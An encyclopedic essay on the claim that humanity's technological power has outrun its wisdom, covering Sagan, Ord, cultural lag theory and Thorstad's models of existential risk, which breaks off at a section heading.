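# Objections to the claim that humanity's technology has outrun its wisdom

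## The wisdom gap argument and the objections to it

The wisdom gap is the alleged shortfall between humanity's technological power and its ability to use that power well. Scientists, philosophers, clergy and technology critics have described it since at least the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in relation to nuclear weapons and more recently to engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Some treat it as a main source of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Critics answer that nobody has defined this wisdom or said how to measure it. They also distrust the people who make the claim, and many expect new technology to solve the problems that older technology created.

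### Statements of the gap

The best-known version comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he granted that many present dangers come from science and technology, but traced them to a deeper cause: "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise." His evidence was largely the delay between inventing a technology and understanding its dangers. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s. Researchers discovered only in 1974 that CFCs attack the ozone layer, and a worldwide ban began to take effect some fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan inferred that humanity has probably created other dangers, perhaps worse ones, that it has not yet discovered.

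He also called the present era "the time of perils". He speculated that civilizations on many planets may discover science and quickly acquire the means to wreck their worlds, and that some limit what they do and pass through this period safely, while others perish. Later writers use the phrase for a more definite hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a short dangerous period.

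The philosopher Toby Ord puts the same contrast at the centre of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He writes that humanity can now destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He is a little more specific than Sagan about what is missing, and lists maturity, coordination and foresight.

Ord opens with the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges near it as warning shots. In Ord's account, the submarine had no radio contact, crew members were passing out from heat and carbon dioxide, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers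 would have been enough to launch. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord concludes that humanity was lucky and cannot rely on luck forever.

The phrase "wisdom gap" is more recent than the idea. Geoff Mulgan, a British scholar of public policy, and Rufus Pollock, an economist, used it in the title of a short research proposal in 2020, Life Itself's *Bridging the Wisdom Gap*. They compare humanity to five-year-olds suddenly handed machine guns. Their graph shows technological and social complexity climbing steeply while wisdom climbs slowly. They add that the wisdom curve might slope downwards, but that only the widening distance matters for their purposes. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap* collects earlier versions of the idea, including Martin Luther King's 1963 line about "guided missiles and misguided men". It also includes a remark by the mathematician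 Norbert Wiener that comes closer to an explanation. Wiener thought that people's folly did limited damage in the past because people could not do very much.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, has brought the phrase to a wider audience. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he co-founded, defines the wisdom gap as the distance between the complexity of the world and people's ability to make sense of it and respond. This idea is broader than Sagan's, since people can fail to make sense of the world without being in danger of destroying it.

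### The existential-risk version and the everyday version

Put together from Sagan and Ord, the existential-risk version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity's destructive power is growing.
2. Humanity's capacity to manage that power is growing more slowly.
3. Some errors in the use of that power are irreversible.
4. Existential risk therefore rises until the capacity to manage power catches up.

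The argument depends heavily on the claim that some errors are irreversible. People have usually learned to manage dangerous technologies by trial and error. After boilers exploded, for example, engineers wrote codes for them. Ord argues that this method fails for existential risks because they "allow no second chances". He counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. A new dark age, however terrible, would not qualify if humanity eventually recovered from it.

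Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on whether they cover only humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward* (2023), concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the destruction of its potential. A future in which machines replaced humans and flourished might not be an existential catastrophe under that wording, but it would be under one that mentions only humanity.

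The argument also does not need risk to be rising, because a constant risk of the size Ord estimates would be alarming enough. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which is a personal judgement and not a measured frequency. If every century carried that chance, the probability of getting through five centuries would be (5/6)⁵, or about 40 per cent, and of getting through ten about 16 per cent. A critic who showed only that the gap between technology and wisdom had stopped widening would therefore not have answered Ord.

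The four steps include technology only as a source of destructive power, although the same technology can also detect and prevent disasters. To reach the conclusion, a proponent has to either assume that growth in protective power does not cancel the growth in destructive power, or count protection as part of the "capacity to manage" and show that it is lagging too.

The everyday version of the wisdom gap argument concerns phones and social media. Voices of VR's interview *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* presents the harms as shortened attention spans, distraction, information overload and polarization. People who hold this version also say that technology has moved faster than the ability to handle it, but they need not claim that anything irreversible will happen. Some of the damage seems repairable through trial and error. Harris's own campaign, Time Well Spent,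 led to new iPhone and Android features that help people use their phones more deliberately.

Writers often combine the two versions of the argument. Life Itself's proposal lists runaway AI and climate catastrophe alongside inequality, anomie, and the food people eat. Distraction may be some evidence that institutions respond slowly, but it is weak evidence that humanity will make a fatal mistake. The existential-risk version needs support from cases like B-59.

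Harris's version of the argument has shifted towards AI. In an interview with the journal editor Sara Frueh, *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially* (2023), he discussed both online misinformation and the governance of AI. By March 2026 he was talking mainly about AI. He opened a podcast conversation, transcribed in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), by pretending, deadpan, that the Center for Humane Technology had closed because every problem was solved. In this imagined world the United States and China had signed an agreement on AI after noticing that they were spreading power "that wasn't matched with the level of wisdom and responsibility".

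### Diagnosis, cure and policy

Defenders and critics of the wisdom gap argument often treat its three claims as one. The first is that humanity's technology has outrun its wisdom. The second is that greater wisdom would close the gap. The third is that humanity should restrain its power until then, for instance by slowing or forbidding certain kinds of research.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Mulgan and Pollock offer a diagnosis and a cure. They ask for a research programme on wisdom and do not call for holding technology back. Sagan accepted the diagnosis but argued against the most sweeping form of the policy, in which humanity would give up advanced technology, return to simple farming and strictly control new knowledge. Sagan wrote that whoever ran the controls would need great power, which would invite abuse and eventually rebellion. Envy and competition would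 tempt people to bring the forbidden tools back, and a society without advanced technology would be helpless against an asteroid on course for Earth.

If Sagan is right, renouncing technology wholesale is a bad policy. But power may still have outrun wisdom, and greater wisdom may still be the remedy, as Sagan believed. His objection also does not apply to narrower restraints, such as a ban on one class of weapon. Denying that the gap exists is a broader objection, because if there is no gap, greater wisdom is not needed to close it and it gives no reason for restraint.

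### The objections

The simplest objection is that wisdom is undefined. Mulgan and Pollock concede that it is "not well-defined". They deliberately avoid a simple definition, though they expect wisdom to involve making good choices and being able to act on them. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calls Sagan and Ord's argument "thin on details" because neither explains much about what becoming wise means or how it would reduce risk.

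Critics also call the claim untestable. There is no common scale for power and wisdom, so it is unclear what observation would show that wisdom had caught up. A proponent can treat a disaster as proof of the gap and attribute an averted disaster, like the one aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, to luck.

Critics call the argument elitist because it compares humanity to a child. Ord describes humanity as an agent in its infancy that must acquire virtues such as prudence and patience, and anyone who calls humanity immature seems to claim a maturity that others lack. Somebody would also have to decide when humanity had grown up, and critics doubt that any group deserves that role.

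Paternalism means restricting people against their will for their own good rather than to protect others. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets is paternalistic, but a law against drunk driving mostly isn't, because it protects other people on the road. The objection is that withholding a technology from adults until they are wise enough for it treats them like the five-year-olds in Mulgan and Pollock's comparison.

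Critics also call the claim self-serving, because those who make it can benefit from it. A company that talks up the dangers of its own products may obtain rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it regulates. Researchers and campaigners can also gain money and influence from public alarm.

Techno-optimists see technological progress as the main source of human good and the best remedy for the problems it causes. They therefore consider the call for wisdom unnecessary and think a slowdown would only delay solutions. Sagan partly agreed. He wrote that threats and the means of avoiding them both come from science and "are racing neck and neck".

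### The argument in current debates about AI

*Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, gives some idea of how often people now use the argument. In it, three management scholars, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme of interviews that often last two or three hours. For the first version they gathered 463 episodes, up to April 2025. Of these, 80 had official transcripts, and the researchers transcribed the other 383 with speech-recognition software.

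Language models then did most of the coding. GPT-4.1 cut each transcript into passages on a single topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked separately on summaries of the passages and broke each argument into a conclusion and the chain of premises behind it. GPT-4.1 compared and merged their results. The models also filled in premises that the conclusion required but the speaker had not stated. The last step was to keep the conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and label each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

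A revised version of September 2026 extends the corpus to episode 493. It contains 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concern existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones. In this material Truong and colleagues found 11 chains, from 10 speakers, that began with technology growing faster than "human wisdom, oversight, and foresight". In the catalogue's summary, powerful tools then reach people who lack good motives or the skill to use them safely, accidents and deliberate abuse become more likely, and a civilisation that fails to manage the danger may destroy itself. The only more frequent pessimistic argument, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, concerned superintelligent AI with goals at odds with human survival.

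The catalogue groups similar arguments under a shared summary, so the ten speakers may not all have used the word "wisdom". The podcast's guests are also not typical of the public. In the first version, about 88 per cent of those who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60 per cent were academics or technology executives.

Several of the objections appear in the same catalogue. Five speakers argued that advanced AI would itself remove existential threats such as engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Four complained that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out more concrete concerns. This line of argument includes the charge that people can use such fear to control regulation. Two dismissed predictions of doom as unfalsifiable speculation, and one attributed the whole discussion to the status anxiety of prominent men in science. None of the optimistic arguments in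 the catalogue depends on what wisdom is or who would judge it.

The researchers also compared 7,477 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic chains of argument about existential risk to find where each pair first diverged. Forecasts were the first point of disagreement about 15 percentage points more often than expected from their share of all premises. Claims about cause and effect were the first point of disagreement 11 to 12 points more often than expected, and value judgements about 5 points less often. On this podcast, at least, the two sides mostly argue about what AI will do and whether people can control it.

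## Cultural lag: a sociological forerunner and its critics

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn proposed that technology and other material conditions usually change first, and that laws, customs and institutions adjust late. He called the delay a cultural lag and thought it caused many of the problems of modern life. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* (Alter 1988) dates the idea's popularity from the 1920s through the 1950s, with a brief revival when atomic power arrived. The idea comes close to the wisdom gap when applied to nuclear weapons, which Briggle and Mitcham's encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* describes as a great leap in scientific knowledge without matching political institutions that could use it wisely.

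Unlike most people who write about the wisdom gap, Ogburn tried to measure one of the cultural lags he described, using dates and casualty figures. Critics still called the idea vague, biased and untestable, but readers can use his data to check how far they were right.

### Ogburn's hypothesis

Ogburn separated material culture, such as houses, factories, machines and raw materials, from the rest of culture. He used "adaptive culture" to mean the laws, customs and policies through which people adjust to material conditions. Some institutions are only partly adaptive. The family, for example, had to adjust to factory work, but its role as a source of affection depends much less on industry.

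Because the parts of a culture depend on each other, a change in material conditions calls for a change in adaptive culture. Until that happens, old rules stay in force under conditions they do not suit. Ogburn called this maladjustment and illustrated it with American forests. Early settlers had more forest than they needed, so cutting it down freely made sense. Americans kept doing so after population and industry had grown and timber had become scarcer. Ogburn judged that forest conservation should have begun a decade or so after the Civil War. He dated the actual movement to 1904 at the earliest, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

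He did not think institutions always change last. People could in principle prepare for a new technology before it arrived, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

Ogburn also had a theory of why technology speeds up, which *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) traces through his later work. Every invention combines earlier ones, so a larger stock produces more new ones, much as capital grows at compound interest. Meanwhile, habit, tradition and vested interests slow the change of institutions. In 1933 a committee on social trends appointed by President Hoover, with Ogburn as its research director, therefore recommended slowing the changes that came too fast and speeding up those that lagged. It wanted "social invention" to keep pace with mechanical invention.

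### The test case: workmen's compensation

Ogburn examined one case in detail, the late adoption of workmen's compensation in the United States. Under this system, an injured worker receives a payment that depends on the injury, without having to sue.

When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and Ogburn thought that the common law of negligence, under which the injured person sued whoever was at fault, dealt with them tolerably well. Machines made accidents far more common. By 1913, according to an estimate he cites, American industry was killing about 25,000 workers a year and disabling 700,000 for at least four weeks. But an injured worker who sued could easily lose, because the employer could avoid liability by showing that the danger was an ordinary risk of the job, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or that a fellow worker had caused it.

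Ogburn dated the end of the lag to 1915, give or take two or three years. No state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910. Five had one at the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 42 by 1921.

The beginning of the lag is harder to date because nobody had counted early industrial accidents, so Ogburn estimated them. The 1870 census recorded about 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. He applied the 1913 death rate for such workers, about one per thousand, and got 3,500 deaths in 1870. Figures from 1917 showed about 30 long disabilities and 100 short ones for every death, which implied another 100,000 long and 350,000 short disabilities in 1870. He argued that even at half these rates the country already needed a compensation system. Judging also by the growth of railways and of coal and iron production, he placed the beginning of the need between 1850 and 1870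 and concluded that the law had lagged by "about a half-century".

He also had to show that workers fared badly in the meantime, since a delay that hurt nobody would not be a maladjustment. His evidence for this was better. In samples from New York and Pennsylvania, between a quarter and a third of the families of married men killed at work received nothing. New York's labor department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44 per cent of the victims got no payment, not even for medical expenses. In Illinois, only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years.

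Ogburn thought that compensation laws also prevented accidents by making them expensive for employers. In a group of iron and steel plants, accident frequency fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. But it had been falling since 1907, before any state had a law in force, so the laws cannot have caused the whole decline.

Ogburn explained the delay by pointing to a division of interests. Industrial workers felt the need for the law, but legislatures that represented everyone had to pass it, and reforms of this kind cost wealthier people money. Ignorance does not explain the delay, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884 and Britain, France and Italy followed in the 1890s. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that greater wisdom closes such gaps, unless wisdom includes the ability to reach political agreement. Ord's version includes that ability, which he calls coordination.

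### Who decides what is well adjusted

Anyone who calls the compensation laws late must believe that they were the right response to industrial accidents. An employer in 1900 who thought negligence law was fair would have seen no lag, while a stricter reformer in 1922 might have seen one that was still going on. Ogburn himself thought that the new laws paid too little and that most of them covered perhaps three-quarters of employees at best.

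Ogburn conceded that whether an institution is well adapted often seems "a matter of argument and opinion rather than a matter of fact". He also noticed that an existing arrangement appears to lag as soon as someone thinks of a better one, because new ideas take time to spread.

Later critics made a more basic objection, that the theory hides value judgments. In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), the sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote that its judgments are "disguised as statements about a time sequence". Alter thinks the idea survived after critics had exposed its subjectivity because this disguise let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. In the 2023 master's thesis *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Heather Osborne finds that the hypothesis presumes "normative progressivism", roughly the belief that the newer arrangement is the better one. Briggle and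 Mitcham add that the word "lag" makes slow adjustment look like failure. People may have good reasons not to catch up with a technology, and may prefer to slow it down.

This criticism applies much less to the existential-risk version of the wisdom gap. Employers and workers disagreed about who should pay for a crushed hand, but hardly anyone regards human extinction as a good adjustment to technology. People still disagree about how much risk is tolerable and what to give up to reduce it. The criticism applies fully to the everyday version, because people do not agree on how much distraction is too much.

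### Shifting terms and missing units

Osborne also accuses Ogburn of ambiguity, and some of Ogburn's examples support the charge. One concerns the Hopi, a farming people in Arizona who lived on top of steep mesas, probably for defence. Ogburn wrote that, about fifty years after the danger of attack had ended, women still carried water up several hundred feet every day. But the change that came first was a peace enforced by the United States government, which is not a technology, and the location of houses, which lagged, is something he elsewhere counts as material culture. In another example, trade unions lag behind large corporations, so both sides are institutions.

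The meaning of "wisdom" varies at least as much, since Ord and the Center for Humane Technology use the word differently. Even a society judged by Ord's list could have some of the items and lack others. It could, for example, be good at predicting dangers but bad at agreeing what to do about them. Thorstad's complaint that Sagan and Ord leave wisdom unexplained is partly about this ambiguity.

In a related objection, the sociologist John Mueller argued in 1938 that writers applied "lag" to things that cannot be compared and to gaps in time that nobody can measure. This is a serious problem for the claim that technology changes faster than institutions, because no single unit can measure the progress of both a locomotive and a statute. Counting inventions and laws would not help much, since one law may matter more than a hundred others.

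But the compensation case does not need such a unit, because Ogburn compared two dates and gave the difference in years. The objection is therefore stronger against some versions of the wisdom gap than others. It is very damaging to Mulgan and Pollock's graph, because their argument depends on the distance between the two curves, and that distance has no unit.

A defender of the existential-risk version does not need the graph. Ord's one-in-six estimate is a probability, and one can argue that a risk that size is too high without putting power and wisdom on the same scale. But that argument is not about wisdom, so the defender would also have to show that the risk is high because people lack wisdom, and not because their interests conflict or because some technologies are very hard to control.

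### Chosen cases and two-way causes

Ogburn said openly that he would consider only cases in which institutions had not changed first. Such cases can illustrate an idea, but they cannot show how common lags are. Osborne lists selective bias among the hypothesis's faults. A fairer test would list inventions without regard to what happened afterwards, then check how institutions responded to each.

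Sagan's examples have the same weakness. He chose CFCs and nuclear weapons because people discovered some of their dangers late, and he did not compare them with technologies whose dangers people foresaw. But this weakness matters less to his conclusion than to Ogburn's, because if a single mistake could be irreversible, humanity could handle most technologies well and still be in danger.

Other critics objected to Ogburn's account of causes. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in his review *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, called the treatment of lag brilliant and convincing. But he argued that culture does nothing by itself: "Human action is the force; culture the result." He thought laws of cultural change that leave out individual behaviour describe social change without explaining it.

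Others accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the view that technology determines how society develops. Briggle and Mitcham cite historians and sociologists, among them Max Weber, who argued that cultural change came before the rise of modern technology in Europe. Mills thought technology itself could lag when entrenched interests use patents to hold it back. Godin finds many determinist statements in Ogburn but considers the accusation too easy. Ogburn also described technology as only one source of change, and in 1933 he and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan wrote that a social invention sometimes comes before a mechanical one.

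The history of compensation supports Allport's point. The leading cases behind the employers' defences date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, when industry was still young. So the law responded early to industrial accidents, in favour of employers. Saying that "the law lagged" hides this, because the phrase covers only the reform that Ogburn wanted.

Nuclear weapons also came from within society, since governments decided to build them. If people and institutions steer technology, it is misleading to describe wisdom as lagging behind technology that develops by itself. That weakens one common way of stating the wisdom gap, but it helps those who call for restraint, because slowing a technology would make little sense if nobody could influence its course.

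### The defence of cultural lag

Ogburn answered his critics in a 1957 article, "Cultural Lag as Theory". He argued that lag is more than a new word because it describes a relationship between parts of culture, and that he had turned the theory into a hypothesis and tested it on industrial accidents. He also broadened the theory, writing that the part of culture that changes first "may be technological, economic, ideological, or anything else" (quoted in Brinkman and Brinkman's later *Cultural Lag*).

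This answers the charge of determinism and accommodates awkward cases like the Hopi. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any pair of changes will fit if anything can lag behind anything. The 1922 version at least implied that institutions would seldom change before technology did.

The economists Richard and June Brinkman defended the idea forty years later in *Cultural lag* (1997), arguing that it helps to explain social problems, predict new ones and suggest policies. They also reported the objection that a theory with "lags" in it becomes so indistinct that it "can be reconciled with virtually any configuration". In their later paper, they were more modest about policy and granted that the theory can identify a problem without providing a way to solve it.

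The Brinkmans also point out that the concept appears in most sociology textbooks. Osborne complains that the textbooks give it a scientific authority it has not earned. Josephine Ruggiero, in *Culture, Change, and Cultural Lag*, holds that the concept is still useful, for instance for thinking about the traffic laws that self-driving cars make obsolete, but finds that sociologists now rarely study it. One would expect a handy label to be widely used and little studied, so this pattern is weak evidence for a theory.

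### What would count against a lag

Osborne concludes that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show it to be wrong. For the compensation case this is too strong. Several findings would have counted against Ogburn:

- Accident records might have shown that machines injured few workers before about 1905. The lag would then have shrunk to a few years.
- Court and insurance records might have shown that most injured workers received prompt and adequate payment under negligence law. There would then have been a delay but no maladjustment.
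- Workers might have been no better off after the compensation laws than before them. The new laws would then not have been a better adjustment.

Ogburn's evidence on payments supported him, but his starting date is much weaker. He had no accident records for 1870, and he never said how many deaths would make a compensation law necessary. A high threshold would almost eliminate the lag, while a low one would stretch it back to the 1840s. Evidence can show that workers suffered under the old law, but the figure of half a century depends partly on his choice of threshold.

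Osborne's verdict is fairer to the general hypothesis. Ogburn set no limit on how long a lag could last and did not say in advance which institutions should change in response to which inventions. So an institution that has not changed counts as lagging, one that changed late counts as having lagged, and one that changed early counts as one of the exceptions he allowed.

In its usual form, the claim that wisdom lags behind power has the same defect. Even the B-59 incident can be used for or against it, since Savitsky's order to prepare the torpedo can be read as immaturity and Arkhipov's refusal as maturity. Proponents seldom say beforehand what would persuade them that wisdom had caught up.

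They could do so by measuring particular delays, as Ogburn did. Sagan's cases already include some, such as the forty years or more between the invention of the first CFCs and the discovery that they damage the ozone layer. Shorter delays in discovering the dangers of later technologies and acting on them would count against the claim that foresight and coordination are not improving.

Such a comparison would make recent delays look short even if nothing had improved, because a danger in a ten-year-old technology cannot have taken forty years to discover. To avoid this, researchers could compare older and newer technologies over the same period after their introduction, for example by asking which dangers people had recognised within twenty years. They would still miss dangers that remain unknown. If a proponent responded to shorter delays by saying that true wisdom is something deeper, the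 claim would again be untestable.

Even clear improvement would not refute the existential-risk version of the claim. Ogburn estimated that industrial accidents killed about 300,000 American men between 1870 and 1910. The country survived to pass better laws, but an irreversible error would leave no chance to do that, however short the delay.

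## The Precipice: greater wisdom as the way out of existential risk

In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord asks humanity to manage today's risks, avert tomorrow's, and become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". The last is the hardest, because a treaty may deal with one dangerous invention, but others will follow. Ord thinks there is time for a great many, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and people who settled other worlds could last for trillions.

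Ord's argument therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk will fall steeply. He expects the next few centuries to decide whether it does, and he relies on greater wisdom to make the reduction last. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that wisdom is a poor reason to expect risk to fall so far.

### Why risk has to fall

If existential risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and its chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be about one in 83 million. In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Ord remarks that a typical species lives about a million years. To have an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity would have to cut the risk to about one in 14,000 per century, less than a two-thousandth of Ord's estimate.

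In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what this means for efforts to reduce risk, using a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let *v* be the value of one century of human existence and *r* the risk of existential catastrophe in each century. The model keeps both constant and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

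v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Thorstad uses a risk of 20 per cent per century to represent the pessimist's view. At that level the whole future is worth four centuries, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f*, while leaving later risks alone, is worth *fv*, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries, counting the present one, so the gain is half a century of value. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

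This is a problem for people who think reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, far more so than relieving poverty. They think so because the future could be enormous, but under a constant high risk it is probably short. In Thorstad's example, an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

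More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. Thorstad first lets the value of a century grow with the square of the time elapsed, so the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 present centuries if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 if it is 20 per cent. He then returns to constant value and supposes that people today could cut the risk in every future century at once. If the risk is 20 per cent, a cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century and a cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

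Reducing risk could still be very worthwhile. If the chance of extinction this century is one in six, cutting it by a tenth would save, in expectation, more than 130 million people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be justified solely by their benefits to people now living, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. He disputes the claim that this work is vastly more important than everything else, which holds only if humanity has a long future.

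### Humanity as a young agent

In his introduction, Ord describes humanity as in its "earliest infancy", with a long adulthood ahead. In the Edge talk, he compares it to an adolescent, old enough to get into trouble but not yet wise. Which stage fits depends on the lifespan one has in mind. Humanity's 200,000 years so far are a fifth of a typical species' lifespan, but a tiny fraction of hundreds of millions of years.

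*Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg 2025) quotes the passage in which Ord develops the comparison. Ord proposes treating humanity as a single group agent, made up of everyone over all time, and asking about its character. He calls traits that help it flourish civilizational virtues and traits that hold it back civilizational vices. The virtues are prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity. Humanity would grow up and make itself safe by acquiring them, and only then begin what Ord calls the Long Reflection, a period spent working out what is valuable.

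Whether a risk is imprudent can depend on whether we are judging one generation or humanity as a whole. A generation that gains some comfort by putting its great-grandchildren at risk may be selfish, but it is not imprudent, because other people will bear the loss. Humanity as a whole would be imprudent to do the same, because it would be gambling with its own future. On patience, Ord quotes the American writer Stewart Brand, who observed that people thought ecological problems were unsolvable because nobody could solve them in a year or two, but that they turned out to be solvable over decades, or sometimes centuries.

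A group can also have traits that its members lack. As Sandberg points out, nobody really wants climate change and nobody can cause it alone. Similarly, better institutions might make humanity more patient even if the average person stayed just as impatient. Thorstad thinks this makes Ord's argument stronger than one that relies on individuals becoming wiser.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to have a virtue. On one view, a group is patient only if most of its members are. Miranda Fricker's account, as Sandberg summarises it, requires the members to commit themselves, as members, to a good end because it is good, and to achieve it reliably. Ryan and Meghan Byerly require only that the group be disposed to act in the way characteristic of the virtue when circumstances call for it. The Byerlys' test seems to be the relevant one for avoiding extinction, because a civilization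 that reliably kept dangerous technologies under control would be safe even if its members had mixed motives.

Sandberg concludes that a civilization could, in principle, have virtues. He also makes the idea of wisdom, which critics call undefined, somewhat more specific. He says a patient civilization makes long-range plans because it understands its situation, and can limit its short-term impulses. Researchers could look for evidence of such planning and restraint. But his general definition of a civilizational virtue covers any acquired trait that "produces good outcomes or is good in itself". If survival is one of the good outcomes, then virtue protects humanity almost by definition, which doesn't explain how it does so.

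Sandberg also grants that one can dispute whether humanity is coordinated enough yet to count as a single civilization. If it is not, calling it an immature agent may be misleading, because it may not be an agent at all. Ord can avoid this objection because he allows that the virtues could simply be a useful way of diagnosing weaknesses and suggesting remedies.

The comparison with a young person describes what humanity lacks, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will mature. Children mature partly because their brains develop on a rough schedule, and adults look after them in the meantime. Humanity has no such schedule and no guardian. Children also learn a great deal by surviving their mistakes, and Ord says that this method will not work for existential risks.

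### Thorstad's model of the time of perils

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends the simple model to a world in which risk does fall, and *High risk, low reward* keeps the same formula. It uses these symbols:

- *v* is the value of one century of human existence.
- *r* is the risk in each century of the perilous period.
- *N* is the length of that period in centuries.
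- *rₗ* is the lower risk in each century afterwards.
- *f* is the fraction by which some action *X* reduces this century's risk.
- *V*(safe) is the value of a future at the lower risk, which is v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ.

The value of the action is then

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V(safe).

The first term is the gain during the perilous period and cannot exceed the value of one century. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large.

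Suppose the perilous period lasts two centuries, with a 20 per cent risk in each. An action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. Without the action, the chance of surviving both centuries is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. With it, the chance is 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 per cent. If the risk in each later century is 0.1 per cent, the safe future is worth 999 centuries, so raising the chance of reaching it by 1.6 percentage points is worth about 15.98 centuries. The action also adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036 centuries of value, within the perilous period. The total is about 16 centuries of value, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model.

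Thorstad's table gives the results of the same calculation for other cases, in centuries of value. In every case, the risk during the perils is 20 per cent and the action cuts this century's share of it by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

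One sentence in the working paper mistakenly gives the value as 160 centuries when the later risk is 0.1 per cent, and Thorstad kept it in the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward*. The formula and the table both give 16 centuries for that case, and 160 for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.

The perilous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad illustrates the first condition with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long and happy life afterwards. It makes sense for that person to try hard to survive the weekend. Someone facing the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

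Humanity would have to become 200 times safer within a few centuries to reach the middle row of the table, and 2,000 times safer to reach the bottom row. Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, which equals the total risk in the bottom row. To reach that row, humanity would have to eliminate practically all the risk it creates, or protect itself from natural risks as well.

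Thorstad adds that the usual reason for thinking risk is high is also a reason to doubt that it will later fall. Pessimists say risk is high because new technologies have brought unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising unless people become much better at managing it.

To defend the hypothesis, Ord does not need to prove that humanity will become wise, but he does need to show that this is a serious possibility. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent forever. The action in the table is then still worth about 16 centuries in expectation. If the chance of the good case is one in a thousand, the figure drops to about a quarter of a century.

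The high values in the table require the risk to be high now and low later in the same world. Showing that people's estimates of the risk will fall is not enough. Suppose nobody knows whether the risk is permanently 20 per cent or permanently 0.1 per cent per century, and both seem equally likely. If humanity survives ten more centuries, the chance that it lives in the dangerous world drops to about 10 per cent, and the average estimate of the risk drops from 10 to 2 per cent, even though nobody has become wiser. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century in either world, because the dangerous world is unlikely to last long anyway and the safe one has little risk to remove.

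### Whether wisdom could lower the risk enough

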